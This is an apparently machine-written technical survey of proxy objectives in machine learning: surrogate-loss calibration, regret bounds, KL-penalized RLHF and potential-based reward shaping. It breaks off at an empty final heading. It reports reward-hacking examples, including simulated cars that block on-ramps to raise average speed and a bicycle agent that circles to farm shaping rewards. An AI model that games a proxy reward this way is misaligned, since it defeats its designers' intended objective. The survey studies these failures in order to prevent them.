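# When proxy training objectives provably preserve the intended optimal behaviour and when they do not

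## What it means for a proxy objective to preserve the intended behaviour

Machine learning engineers rarely train a system directly on what they want from it. They may want a filter that mislabels as few emails as possible, or a chatbot whose answers people find useful, but training requires a quantity that a computer can calculate repeatedly and improve in small steps. The *target objective* is the quantity the designer wants to be high (or low), such as true reward or classification accuracy. The *proxy objective* is the quantity that training optimizes instead. For some pairs of objectives, mathematicians have proved that whatever does best on the proxy also does best on the target, but for others a short calculation shows that it does not.

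The simplest case is supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. A two-class classifier f outputs a number f(x), and the sign of that number is its prediction, +1 or −1. The goal is to minimize the error rate, P(sign f(X) ≠ Y), where Y is the correct label. For many kinds of classifier, finding the one with the fewest errors on a sample is computationally intractable (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006, *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*). Practitioners therefore minimize a *surrogate loss*, a proxy that is usually smooth or convex. AdaBoost, for example, uses exp(−Y·f(X)), which is close to zero for confident correct answers and grows steeply as wrong answers become more confident.

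How much this substitution harms performance depends partly on the *model class*, the set of classifiers (or reward functions, or policies) that the chosen model can represent. Older guarantees for surrogate losses assume a class containing practically every function. Zhong (2025) argues in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that these guarantees are not relevant to training a narrower class, such as linear classifiers.

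In reinforcement learning, a program isn't shown the correct actions. It acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with simulated human drivers. The target is a short total commute for everyone. Average speed seems a sensible proxy because faster traffic means shorter commutes in ordinary driving. But cars trained on average speed learned to block the highway's on-ramps, which raised the average by keeping highway traffic flowing freely while the vehicles on the ramps waited indefinitely.

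### Policies, returns and regret

The standard mathematical description of such a task is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, this is the probability of each response to each prompt.

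The *discounted return* of one run adds up the rewards and gives later ones less weight:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The value of a policy, J(π), is the average of G over the runs the policy produces, and an optimal policy is one with the highest J. *Regret* is how far a policy or classifier falls short of the best achievable value of the target objective. For a policy, it is J(π*) − J(π), where π* is optimal and J is computed with the true reward. For a classifier, it is the error rate minus the lowest possible error rate.

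One more quantity matters for language models. The *KL divergence* from one distribution to another is an average log-ratio of their probabilities:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human comparisons of responses and then train a policy π on that reward model. They usually subtract a KL penalty to keep π close to the *reference policy* π₀, the model before training on the reward model. The penalty is zero when π and π₀ agree and grows as they diverge.

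In a toy problem, a single decision leads to one of three outcomes, A, B or C, with true rewards 3, 2 and 0. Because there is only one step, discounting has no effect and a policy is three probabilities, one for each outcome. One proxy cubes every reward, and another doubles every reward and adds 5.

| Policy | True reward | Cubed | Doubled, plus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 3 | 27 | 11 |
| Always B | 2 | 8 | 9 |
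| Always C | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Coin flip between A and C | 1.5 | 13.5 | 8 |

### Four grades of guarantee

The weakest-sounding guarantee about the optimum is that the proxy and the target have *the same optimal policies*. Cubing meets this condition because always choosing A is best in both columns.

A much stricter guarantee is *the same ordering of all policies*, meaning that of any two policies, the one with the higher proxy score also has the higher target score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call reward functions "equivalent" only if they agree in this way. Cubing the reward doesn't guarantee this agreement. The coin flip scores lower than B on true reward (1.5 against 2) but higher on cubed reward (13.5 against 8). This happens because cubing keeps the order of the rewards but stretches the gaps between them, and those gaps affect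 the average when outcomes are random. Skalse and colleagues' motivating example works the same way, with an agent that can stay where it is or move to one of two other places with even odds.

Doubling every reward and adding 5 doesn't change the ranking of policies, because if every reward r becomes ar + b, with a positive, then every policy's average J becomes aJ + b. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes this kind of change as familiar from utility theory. In longer tasks, the whole return has to change linearly, as a lemma in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) states. Adding 5 at every step can change the ranking if some runs end sooner than others, because the longer runs collect more fives.

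*Bounded regret* gives up on exact agreement and limits the damage instead. In the supervised setting, Bartlett and colleagues proved a bound of the form

ψ(regret in error rate) ≤ regret in surrogate loss

where ψ is a nondecreasing function that they compute from the surrogate. The bound has force exactly when the surrogate is calibrated, meaning that at every input a prediction with the wrong sign costs strictly more than the best prediction. The toy problem has a bound like this too. Moving probability from A to B costs 1 in true reward and 19 in cubed reward per unit moved, and moving it from A to C costs 3 and 27. True regret is therefore never more than a ninth of cubed regret. A policy within 0.9 of the maximum of 27 is within 0.1 of the true maximum of 3. So cubing, which scrambles the ordering, still comes with a decent promise about policies near the top.

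Another kind of regret bound uses a distance between two reward functions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) construct such distances in *STARC*. If a policy change does not lower the proxy score, the loss in true reward is at most a constant times the distance times the range of achievable true rewards. This bound covers changes between any two policies, including ones far from the optimum. For cubing, the worst change that does not lower the proxy score replaces B with a policy that yields A with probability 8/27 and C otherwise. Both score 8 on the cubed rewards, but the true reward drops from 2 to about 0.89.

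The last grade is *improvement over the starting policy*. Laidlaw and colleagues use it to define reward hacking, which they say occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy did. They also prove a lower bound on the true improvement. The bound takes the gain in proxy reward and subtracts a term that grows as the trained policy visits situations that were rare under the starting policy. A policy can improve on the starting policy and still be far from the best one available.

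Ordering policies the same way is the strongest of the four criteria. It implies the same optimal policies, corresponds to a distance of zero in the STARC bound, and ensures that any improvement over the starting policy on the proxy is also an improvement on the true reward. Having the same optimal policies implies much less. Suppose training starts from always choosing B, moves toward the optimum and stops at the coin flip between A and C. The cubed score rises from 8 to 13.5, but the true reward falls from 2 to 1.5. A shared optimum also doesn't guarantee a useful regret bound. A proxy that rewards A, B and C with 3, 2 and 2.999 has the right optimum, but always choosing C scores only 0.001 below that optimum on the proxy and 3 below it on the target.

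If a bound on target regret shrinks to zero as proxy regret does, any exact optimum of the proxy is also optimal for the target, but a bound that leaves a fixed remainder does not guarantee this. Either bound shows an improvement over the starting policy only if that policy's target regret was larger than the bound. Improvement over the starting policy does not imply any of the other three properties.

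In one important case, preserving the optimal policies also preserves the ordering of all policies. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) show in *Calculus on MDPs* that this holds for any bonus term that can be added to the reward without changing the optimal policies, whatever the original reward was. If the original reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so every policy must also be optimal under the bonus alone. The bonus therefore adds the same amount to every policy's value and cannot change their order.

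### The same outcomes under a KL penalty

Suppose instead that training maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty of weight 1, and that the reference policy chooses A, B and C with equal probability. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives the general solution for a penalty of weight β, which is to multiply each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. For rewards of 3, 2 and 0, the factors are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the best policy chooses A with probability of about 0.71, B with about 0.26 and C with about 0.04.

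Adding 5 to every reward multiplies all three factors by the same number, which cancels, so the optimum does not change. Doubling the rewards was harmless earlier, but here it has the same effect as halving the penalty and moves the optimum to about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. Cubing the original rewards leaves B with a probability of about six in a billion.

Whether the doubling did any harm depends on the target. It raises average true reward from 2.64 to 2.87, which is better for a designer who cares only about reward. But it also lowers the original penalized objective from 2.25 to 2.16, so the result is worse if the designer also wanted the penalty, perhaps because the reward model is unreliable far from the reference policy. Even without the doubling, the penalty moves the optimum. The policy that maximizes the original penalized objective has zero regret on that objective but a regret of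 0.36 in plain reward, since always choosing A would earn 3. That policy is still a clear improvement over the reference policy, which averages 1.67. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) contains the same warning for learning algorithms, that a good result on penalized regret need not carry over to ordinary regret.

The reference policy also limits which responses training can produce. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes the penalized step as reweighting responses that the base model already supports. If the reference policy gave A a probability of zero, no reward, however large, would make the trained policy produce A.

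The same issue arises with real reward models. Wang and colleagues consider one response that people would prefer to a reference answer 99% of the time and a second that they would prefer 99.9% of the time. With the usual rewards and a penalty of weight 1, training multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10. If the rewards are first put through an increasing transformation that flattens the top end, the ranking of the responses stays the same but the factor falls to about 1.01.

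So whether a change to the reward is harmless depends on how the reward will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) catalogues reward changes on this basis. Many changes preserve the optimal policy in one fixed environment, but fewer preserve policies that are deliberately somewhat random. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) compares two of the results. Positive scaling preserves the ordering of policies, as do additions based on a potential function (a number assigned to each state) and changes that keep each action's expected reward the same. The last two also preserve two common kinds of randomized policy, but scaling does not. The doubling above shows this failure in a single step, because a KL penalty toward a uniform reference is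 equivalent to an entropy bonus.

The available options also matter: if the sure choice of A is removed and the agent must pick between B and the coin flip, cubing changes even the best action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues conclude from this sort of case that error-free comparisons between outcomes, which reveal only their order, give too little information to find the best policy in a stochastic environment. Some methods, however, use only the order. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each reward with its rank among the reference policy's responses, and any strictly increasing transformation, including cubing, preserves those ranks.

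Whether a proxy preserves the intended behaviour can also depend on the training algorithm. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed policy gradient, the usual family of methods for training language models on rewards. In one experiment, the best output had a true reward of 1, a mediocre output 0.8 and all others −1. When the starting policy was much likelier to produce the mediocre output than the best one, training on the true rewards shifted probability to the mediocre output and stalled there. Cutting that output's reward to −1, an error that changes how the reward ranks policies, made training shift probability directly to the best output. Both reward functions have the same optimum, but training takes longer to reach it with the correct one. Shang and colleagues proved that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare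 enough.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof covers only the cases that meet its assumptions, but it covers all of them, including those nobody has tried. For example, Bartlett and colleagues derive their basic bound for averages over a whole population and for the class of all measurable functions. This choice excludes errors from small samples and limited models, so applying the bound to a small linear classifier trained on a few thousand examples requires further arguments.

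The coin flip alone refutes the claim that increasing transformations always preserve the ordering of policies, even if training with cubed rewards usually succeeds. It doesn't show how often such cases occur. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable when some policy change raises one and lowers the other, but they add that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking".

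Experiments can show how often and how far optimizing a proxy departs from the intended objective, at least for the systems that researchers test, but they need a target that can be measured. A traffic simulator can report commute times exactly, whereas human approval of a chatbot's answers is much harder to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of the true reward and trained on a smaller one, and they found that enough optimization could exploit the larger model too. Such experiments measure how well one model of human judgement tracks another. It can also be hard to tell why a policy trained on a learned reward does badly, because, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues note, the fault may lie with the reward or with the optimization.

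Observations of systems in ordinary use come from the conditions people care about, and a single well-documented failure shows that the problem is not confined to toy examples. But there is usually no measured target to compare the proxy against, and no count of the proxies that worked, because people write up strange failures and rarely report successes.

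## Proofs that a surrogate loss recovers the best classifier

Training a model through small changes requires information about which changes would improve it. The error count seldom provides this information, because a small change to a parameter usually leaves every prediction the same, so the slope of the count is zero almost everywhere. Other methods of minimizing the number of training errors are often intractable.

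The usual surrogates replace the count of errors with a function φ of the *margin* u = y·f(x), the true label (+1 or −1) times the classifier's score. The margin is positive when the prediction is right, and larger when a right prediction is more confident. Support vector machines use the hinge loss max(0, 1 − u), logistic regression uses log(1 + e^−u), and AdaBoost uses e^−u. All three are convex. If the score is linear in the model's parameters, the average loss is convex in those parameters too, so an algorithm that keeps reducing the loss cannot get trapped in a poor local minimum.

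All three losses, rescaled where necessary, are also upper bounds on the error count, so a low surrogate loss implies a low error rate, but this guarantee is weak. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions*, give the example of a single input whose label is random. If the rarer label occurs 30% of the time, the lowest possible error rate is 0.3 and the lowest possible average hinge loss is 0.6. From the bound, we know only that the error rate is at most 0.6, which isn't enough to conclude that minimizing the hinge loss produced the best classifier.

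### One input at a time

A better argument starts from a single input. Suppose that emails with a certain wording are spam (label +1) with probability p, and that the classifier gives them the score s. The expected loss on these emails is the *conditional risk*:

C(s) = p·φ(s) + (1 − p)·φ(−s)

With p = 0.8, the hinge loss has its lowest conditional risk, 0.4, at a score of 1, and the logistic loss has its lowest, about 0.50, at a score of about 1.39. If the score must be zero or negative, the lowest risk is 1 for hinge and 0.69 for logistic, both at a score of zero. For both losses, the lowest risk with the wrong sign is therefore strictly higher than the lowest risk overall. A calibrated loss has this property for every p other than ½, with a score of zero counting as wrong.

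The best scores under logistic loss and hinge loss both have the right sign, but their values differ. *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates* (Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi, 2019) gives the best score as log(p/(1 − p)) for logistic loss, where p is the probability that an email is spam, and as +1 or −1 for hinge loss. We can therefore calculate p from the best logistic score, while the best hinge score is the same for emails that are spam 51% of the time and 99% of the time.

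Calibration is a condition on one input, but it settles what happens over the whole population:

1. A classifier's overall surrogate loss is the average of C over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs.
2. If the classifier can take any score at any input without affecting its scores elsewhere, the lowest overall loss is the average of the lowest values of C.
3. A classifier that attains the lowest overall loss must attain the lowest value of C at every input, except perhaps on a set of probability zero. Its shortfalls are never negative, so they can average to zero only if practically all of them are zero.
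4. By calibration, its score then has the sign of the more common label wherever p differs from ½. Predicting the more common label everywhere is exactly what minimizes the error rate, and where p is ½ both predictions are equally good.

So the best classifier for a calibrated loss is also the best for the target, for any data distribution. Step 2 requires that choosing the best score separately at each input yields a legitimate function. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) give the argument for this in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*.

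Sometimes no score minimises the surrogate loss. For example, if an email is certain to be spam, the exponential loss keeps falling as the score grows. Bartlett and colleagues therefore also proved a version for classifiers that only approach the lowest loss. They showed that a loss is calibrated exactly when, for every distribution, driving the surrogate loss towards its lowest value also drives the error rate towards its lowest value.

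### The slope at zero

Bartlett and colleagues showed that a convex loss φ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and φ′(0) is negative, so there is no need to check every p.

The proof that the test is sufficient is short. When p > ½, the slope of C at a score of zero is (2p − 1)·φ′(0), which is negative, so C is less than φ(0) at some small positive score. Because C is convex, it lies on or above its tangent at zero, and that tangent is above φ(0) at every negative score. At every score with the wrong sign, C is therefore at least φ(0), which is strictly more than its minimum. The same argument with the signs reversed covers p < ½.

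The hinge loss passes because its kink is at u = 1, not at zero. The perceptron loss, max(0, −u), is the same function moved one unit to the left, and it fails because its slope changes from −1 to 0 at u = 0. Its conditional risk is (1 − p)·s for positive scores and p·|s| for negative ones, so the minimum is zero, at s = 0, for every p. A classifier that outputs zero for every email therefore achieves the lowest possible perceptron loss without learning anything. Changing how ties at zero are broken would not help, because a score of −0.001 for emails that are spam 80% of the time gives an expected loss of only 0.0008, and shrinking the score further brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero while the prediction stays wrong.

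A convex loss with a kink at zero is not calibrated, even if it is strictly convex. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals e^−2u for negative margins and e^−u for positive ones. This loss is strictly convex and decreases everywhere, yet for any p between 1/3 and 2/3 the best score is zero. A loss can also be calibrated without being convex. The S-shaped loss 1 − tanh(u) is an example, though it is harder to minimize.

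### From surrogate regret to error regret

Training stops short of the exact minimum, so it matters how much a small surrogate regret (the gap between a classifier's surrogate loss and the lowest possible) can hide. Suppose again that p = 0.8 and the classifier predicts the wrong label. Its error rate on these emails is 0.8 instead of 0.2, so the mistake adds 0.6, which is |2p − 1|. Call this amount θ. For a convex calibrated loss, the same mistake adds at least

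ψ(θ) = φ(0) − (lowest value of C when p = (1 + θ)/2)

to the surrogate loss. Regret in the error rate is the average of θ over the inputs with the wrong sign, counting the others as zero. Surrogate regret is at least the corresponding average of ψ(θ). Since ψ is convex, applying it to an average gives no more than averaging its values (Jensen's inequality). That yields the bound from the previous section, ψ(error regret) ≤ surrogate regret.

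For hinge loss, φ(0) is 1 and the lowest conditional risk is 2(1 − p) = 1 − θ, so ψ(θ) = θ. A surrogate regret of 0.02 then allows an error regret of at most 0.02. For logistic loss, φ(0) is log 2 and the lowest conditional risk is the entropy of the label, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Substituting p = (1 + θ)/2 gives

ψ(θ) = ½[(1 + θ) log(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) log(1 − θ)] ≥ θ²/2

so error regret is at most the square root of twice the surrogate regret. A surrogate regret of 0.02 now allows √0.04 = 0.2, ten times as much.

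| Loss | Formula | ψ(θ) | Largest error regret at a surrogate regret of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − u) | θ | 0.02 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − u)² | θ² | 0.14 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^−u) | about θ²/2 | 0.20 |
| Exponential | e^−u | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.20 |
| Perceptron | max(0, −u) | 0 | no bound |

An error regret of 0.2 can actually occur. If emails are spam 60% of the time and the classifier gives them a score just below zero, its error rate is 0.6, compared with a best possible 0.4. Its logistic loss is about 0.693, compared with a best possible 0.673, so the logistic regret is only 0.02. The same classifier has a hinge regret of 0.2, which makes the mistake much easier to see in the hinge loss. To guarantee an error regret of 0.02 with logistic loss, training must reduce the surrogate regret to about 0.0002.

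The difference comes entirely from cases like this one, where p is near ½. If every kind of email were at least 80% spam or at least 80% legitimate, each wrong sign would add at least 0.19 to the logistic loss, and a surrogate regret of 0.02 would limit the error regret to at most about 0.06. Bartlett and colleagues proved a general version, in which the bound improves when p is rarely near ½, even if nobody knows how rarely.

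### What smoothness costs

The square root in the logistic bound turns out to be typical. Mao and colleagues proved that error regret can grow as fast as the square root of surrogate regret, and no faster, near zero, for every convex margin loss that is twice continuously differentiable with a negative slope and positive curvature at zero. The reason is visible in a quadratic approximation. Near a score of zero,

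C(s) ≈ φ(0) + θ·φ′(0)·s + ½·φ″(0)·s²

and choosing the best s lowers this by θ²·φ′(0)²/(2φ″(0)). For a nearly even input, then, getting the sign right improves the surrogate only by an amount proportional to θ², although it improves the error rate by θ. Putting in the logistic loss's slope of −½ and curvature of ¼ gives back θ²/2.

Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014), in *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates*, studied the losses (1/γ)·log(1 + exp(γ(1 − u))), which approach the hinge loss as γ grows. They concluded that a small surrogate regret guarantees less about classification error for smoother losses, those with smaller γ. Calculating ψ supports this. For a surrogate regret of 0.02, the largest possible error regret is about 0.12 at γ = 1 and about 0.03 at γ = 10. However, their simplified bound is too optimistic. At γ = 1, an input with p = 0.56 and a score just below zero has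 a surrogate regret of 0.0195 and an error regret of 0.12, but the bound limits the error regret to about 0.095. Their result that a well-chosen γ can beat the usual 1/√n rate for n training examples relies on this bound.

Gradient methods, however, minimize smooth losses faster. After T steps, the surrogate regret is on the order of 1/T for a smooth convex loss and 1/√T for the hinge. Converting surrogate regret to classification regret takes the square root of the smooth loss's 1/T, which gives 1/√T, so the two losses have the same worst-case rate.

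This trade-off is avoidable, though researchers suspected otherwise for years. The square-root theorem needs curvature at zero, and a smooth function can be straight there. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, build a smooth loss that is a straight line for margins between −1 and 1 and curves outside that range. Along the straight part, the conditional risk falls by θ for each unit of score in the right direction, so a score of 1 already improves on φ(0) by θ. Hence ψ(θ) ≥ θ, which is as good a bound as the hinge loss has.

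### More than two classes

With several classes, the model usually produces one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Cross-entropy with a softmax, the standard loss for neural network classifiers, is the natural extension of logistic loss to this setting. Mao and colleagues proved that it has the same square-root rate.

The hinge loss is harder to extend to more than two classes. In Crammer and Singer's multiclass version, the loss is the amount by which the correct class's lead over its strongest rival falls short of 1. Suppose the three classes at some input have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If their scores are equal, the loss is 1. Raising the score of the likeliest class by a small amount a lowers the loss by a in 40% of cases and raises it by a in the other 60%, so the expected loss becomes 1 + 0.2a. Whenever no class has a majority, equal scores are optimal,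 and the classifier has no basis for choosing the likeliest class. The hinge loss works well for two classes, but this multiclass version fails in the same way as the perceptron.

Outputs can also be structured, such as a grammatical tag for every word in a sentence. Nowak-Vila and colleagues show how to build consistent smooth surrogates for such problems by estimating expected features of the output and then choosing the output with the lowest estimated target loss. The same trained scores can therefore be used for several target losses by changing only the last step. They exclude the structured support vector machine, which earlier work had shown to be inconsistent. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) goes further by constructing a convex smooth surrogate with a linear regret bound for any target loss with finitely many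 predictions and labels. This construction needs its own rule for turning scores into predictions, so taking the highest score may not be enough.

### Ranking

In classification, finding the best prediction for a single input is trivial once the probabilities are known, but in ranking it can be hard even then. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, considered a search engine that scores the results for a query and sorts them, with a penalty for each pair in the wrong order. They showed that finding the best ordering for one query is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The problem is hard because people's preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Most convex surrogates can be minimized efficiently, so unless P = NP, they cannot be consistent for this target.

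The usual surrogates, which apply a convex loss to the score difference of each compared pair, are inconsistent even when preferences are orderly. Duchi and colleagues proved this under a low-noise condition, which requires the net preference for one item over another to be at least as large as the net preferences along any chain between them. These surrogates include the pairwise logistic loss, and a related loss is used in methods for training language models on human comparisons.

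The failure occurs with these proportions from their proof: 50% of comparisons place item 1 above item 3, 24% place 3 above 1, 25% place 1 above 2, and 1% place 2 above 3. The ordering 1, 2, 3 contradicts only the 24%, and no ordering does better. But minimizing the pairwise exponential loss gives scores of 0 for item 1, about −0.43 for item 3 and about −1.82 for item 2, which puts items 2 and 3 in the wrong order. The logistic loss produces the same ordering. Comparisons between items 1 and 3 conflict, which keeps their scores close together. No comparison places 2 above 1, so lowering item 2's score keeps reducing the loss until the penalty from the 1% of comparisons that place 2 above 3 outweighs the gain. The resulting ordering contradicts 25% of comparisons instead of 24%, a small difference that more data would not remove.

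Duchi and colleagues also found a surrogate that works under low noise. It is linear in the score differences, with an added penalty that stops the scores from growing without bound. Its best score for each item increases with the item's total net preference over all the others. In the example these totals are 0.51, −0.24 and −0.27, which gives the correct ordering. On a dataset of 100,000 film ratings, the surrogate's average test loss was 0.461 with the largest training set, against 0.474 for both pairwise hinge and pairwise logistic loss. This result is encouraging but doesn't test the consistency proof, which does not apply to the linear model used in the experiment. In later work, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan argued that existing ranking methods fail under reasonable assumptions about how the data arise, and proposed a strategy based on aggregating preferences.

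### The freedom to score every input separately

The positive results depend on step 2 of the proof, where the classifier takes the best score at each input without affecting its scores at other inputs. This is possible because Bartlett and colleagues assume the class of all measurable functions.

A linear spam filter cannot set its score for each email independently. Raising the score for one email also raises the scores of others that share its words, so the filter's lowest achievable average loss may be higher than the average of the lowest possible losses at each input. Mao and colleagues call this difference the *minimizability gap*. It appears in their regret bounds as a constant that further training does not shrink. An adversary who can slightly alter inputs causes a similar difficulty, because the loss at one input then depends on the scores of nearby inputs.

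The gap vanishes for the class of all measurable functions and in realizable cases, which Mao and colleagues consider particularly relevant to complex neural networks. Cao and colleagues defend using the broad class, arguing that models with very many parameters are expressive enough. That may well be a reasonable approximation for a large network, but whether it holds depends on the network and its data, and the calibration theorem simply assumes it.

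## Proofs that a shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged

An agent that earns a reward only for finishing a task may take a very long time to finish it even once. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for signs of progress, which is called *reward shaping*. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap, it earned rewards while riding towards the goal and lost nothing while riding away.

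A task with three states has the same problem. The agent starts at S and can only move to a waypoint W. From W it can go back to S or enter the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight to the goal is worth 0.9, since the reward comes on the second step, and shuttling between S and W forever is worth 0. Suppose we add a bonus of 1 for every arrival at W. Going straight to the goal is then worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, but shuttling forever is worth 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, so the best policy no longer reaches the goal.

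### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell found a kind of bonus that avoids this. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The shaping bonus adds reward when the agent enters a state with high potential and subtracts reward when the agent leaves it. The optimal policies with this bonus are provably the same as those without it. In the example, let W have a potential of 5, and let S and the goal each have a potential of 0.

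| | Plain bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from S to W | 1 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Moving from W to S | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Moving from W to the goal | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Total bonus for finishing | 1 | 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 |
| Total bonus for shuttling | 5.26 | 0 |
| Total return for finishing | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Total return for shuttling | 5.26 | 0 |

The quickest proof adds up the bonuses over a run of T steps. Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with the same discount, once as a credit when the agent arrives and once as a charge when it leaves. These pairs cancel, so the sum telescopes:

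F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻¹F(s_T₋₁, s_T) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence because it doesn't choose where it starts. Every policy's value therefore changes by the same amount. For example, if S had a potential of 2 instead of 0, finishing and shuttling would both fall in value by 2.

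Shaping therefore preserves the ordering of all policies. Regret doesn't change either, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Unlike the calibration theorem for surrogate losses, the result still holds when a model can represent only some policies, because the shift is the same for every policy.

Ng, Harada and Russell's argument uses Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping subtracts the state's potential, Φ(s), from Q(s, a). This amount is the same for every action available in s, so the action with the highest Q does not change. Without discounting, they also require that every policy eventually reaches a final state where rewards stop, and that this state has a potential of zero.

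### What the converse claims

By the necessity half of the theorem, any bonus that is not potential-based changes the optimal policies for at least one combination of transition probabilities and true reward. So only potential-based bonuses are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies when the designer knows nothing about the transition probabilities or the true reward.

Some other bonuses are harmless in some tasks. If the bonus for entering W is 0.2 instead of 1, shuttling is worth about 1.05 and finishing 1.1, so the agent should still finish. But if the reward for reaching the goal is 0.9 instead of 1, finishing is worth only 1.01 and the same bonus makes shuttling optimal. Someone who knows the goal's reward can check whether the 0.2 bonus is safe, but the theorem is about people who don't know it.

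Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that any non-trivial environment has bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged but that the usual potential-based forms cannot express. Their method changes a bonus only if it would make a worse action look better than the best one or break a tie between equally good actions, and then only enough to prevent this. Applying the rule exactly requires the optimal values, which the agent is still trying to learn, so in practice the method uses estimates from the agent's own value networks.

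### Shaping as a gradient

The word "potential" comes from physics, where the energy needed to climb a hill against gravity depends on the heights of the two ends, not on the path between them. *Calculus on MDPs* makes the analogy exact by treating states as points and possible transitions as arrows. The *gradient* of Φ assigns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each arrow from s to s′, and the discounted return of a run is a line integral along its arrows. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave call a reward function conservative if all infinite runs from the same state have the same return. They prove that the conservative reward functions are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials.

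In vector calculus, the curl of a field measures how much it circulates around a point, and the curl of a gradient is zero. With discounting, a fair comparison needs two routes with the same start, end and number of steps. Suppose the agent in the example can also wait at S. Going to W and back takes two steps, and so does waiting twice. The plain bonus gives 1 for the first route and 0 for the second. The potential-based bonus gives 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 for the first and also 0 for the second. The bicycle's reward did circulate, since riding a full circle gave a net positive reward.

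Every bonus that preserves the optimal policies has zero curl, so a bonus with non-zero curl changes the optimal policies for some task. Proving the converse, that every bonus with zero curl preserves the optimal policies, requires assumptions about which transitions are possible.

The same framework strengthens the necessity half. Designers usually know something about the dynamics, such as that a robot cannot pass through walls. Jenner and colleagues showed that ruling out impossible transitions does not make any new kinds of bonus safe, as long as the agent could have some control over where it goes next. Having some control means that wherever two next states are possible, two different actions must be able to lead to them. Some condition like this is needed because an agent with only one action in each state has only one policy, which no bonus can make suboptimal.

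### When episodes end

The term γᵀΦ(s_T) dropped out of the proof because the run never ended, but most training runs do end. For example, an agent might choose between endings worth 1 and 0.8, with a potential of 0.5 at the worse ending and zero everywhere else. With a discount of 0.9, the worse ending now earns 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.25, more than the better ending's 1.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, identified this problem with a more extreme example. One ending gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. Shaping makes the second ending the better choice for any discount factor above 10/99.

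The original theorem still holds because it treats a finished task as one that stays in its last state forever. In the 0.8 example, each further step in that state would reduce the reward by 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05. Discounted to the agent's starting point, these reductions total 0.45, exactly the amount by which the worse ending was over-rewarded. They are never applied if the software stops the episode when the task finishes.

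The remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state a run stops in, including when the run hits a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential when an agent passes through it mid-run. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last step's bonus to zero instead, but that leaves over the potential of the second-to-last state. The same issue arises with several agents. Potential-based shaping normally preserves a game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, but a leftover potential at the end can create a new equilibrium.

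### Potentials that change, or depend on the action

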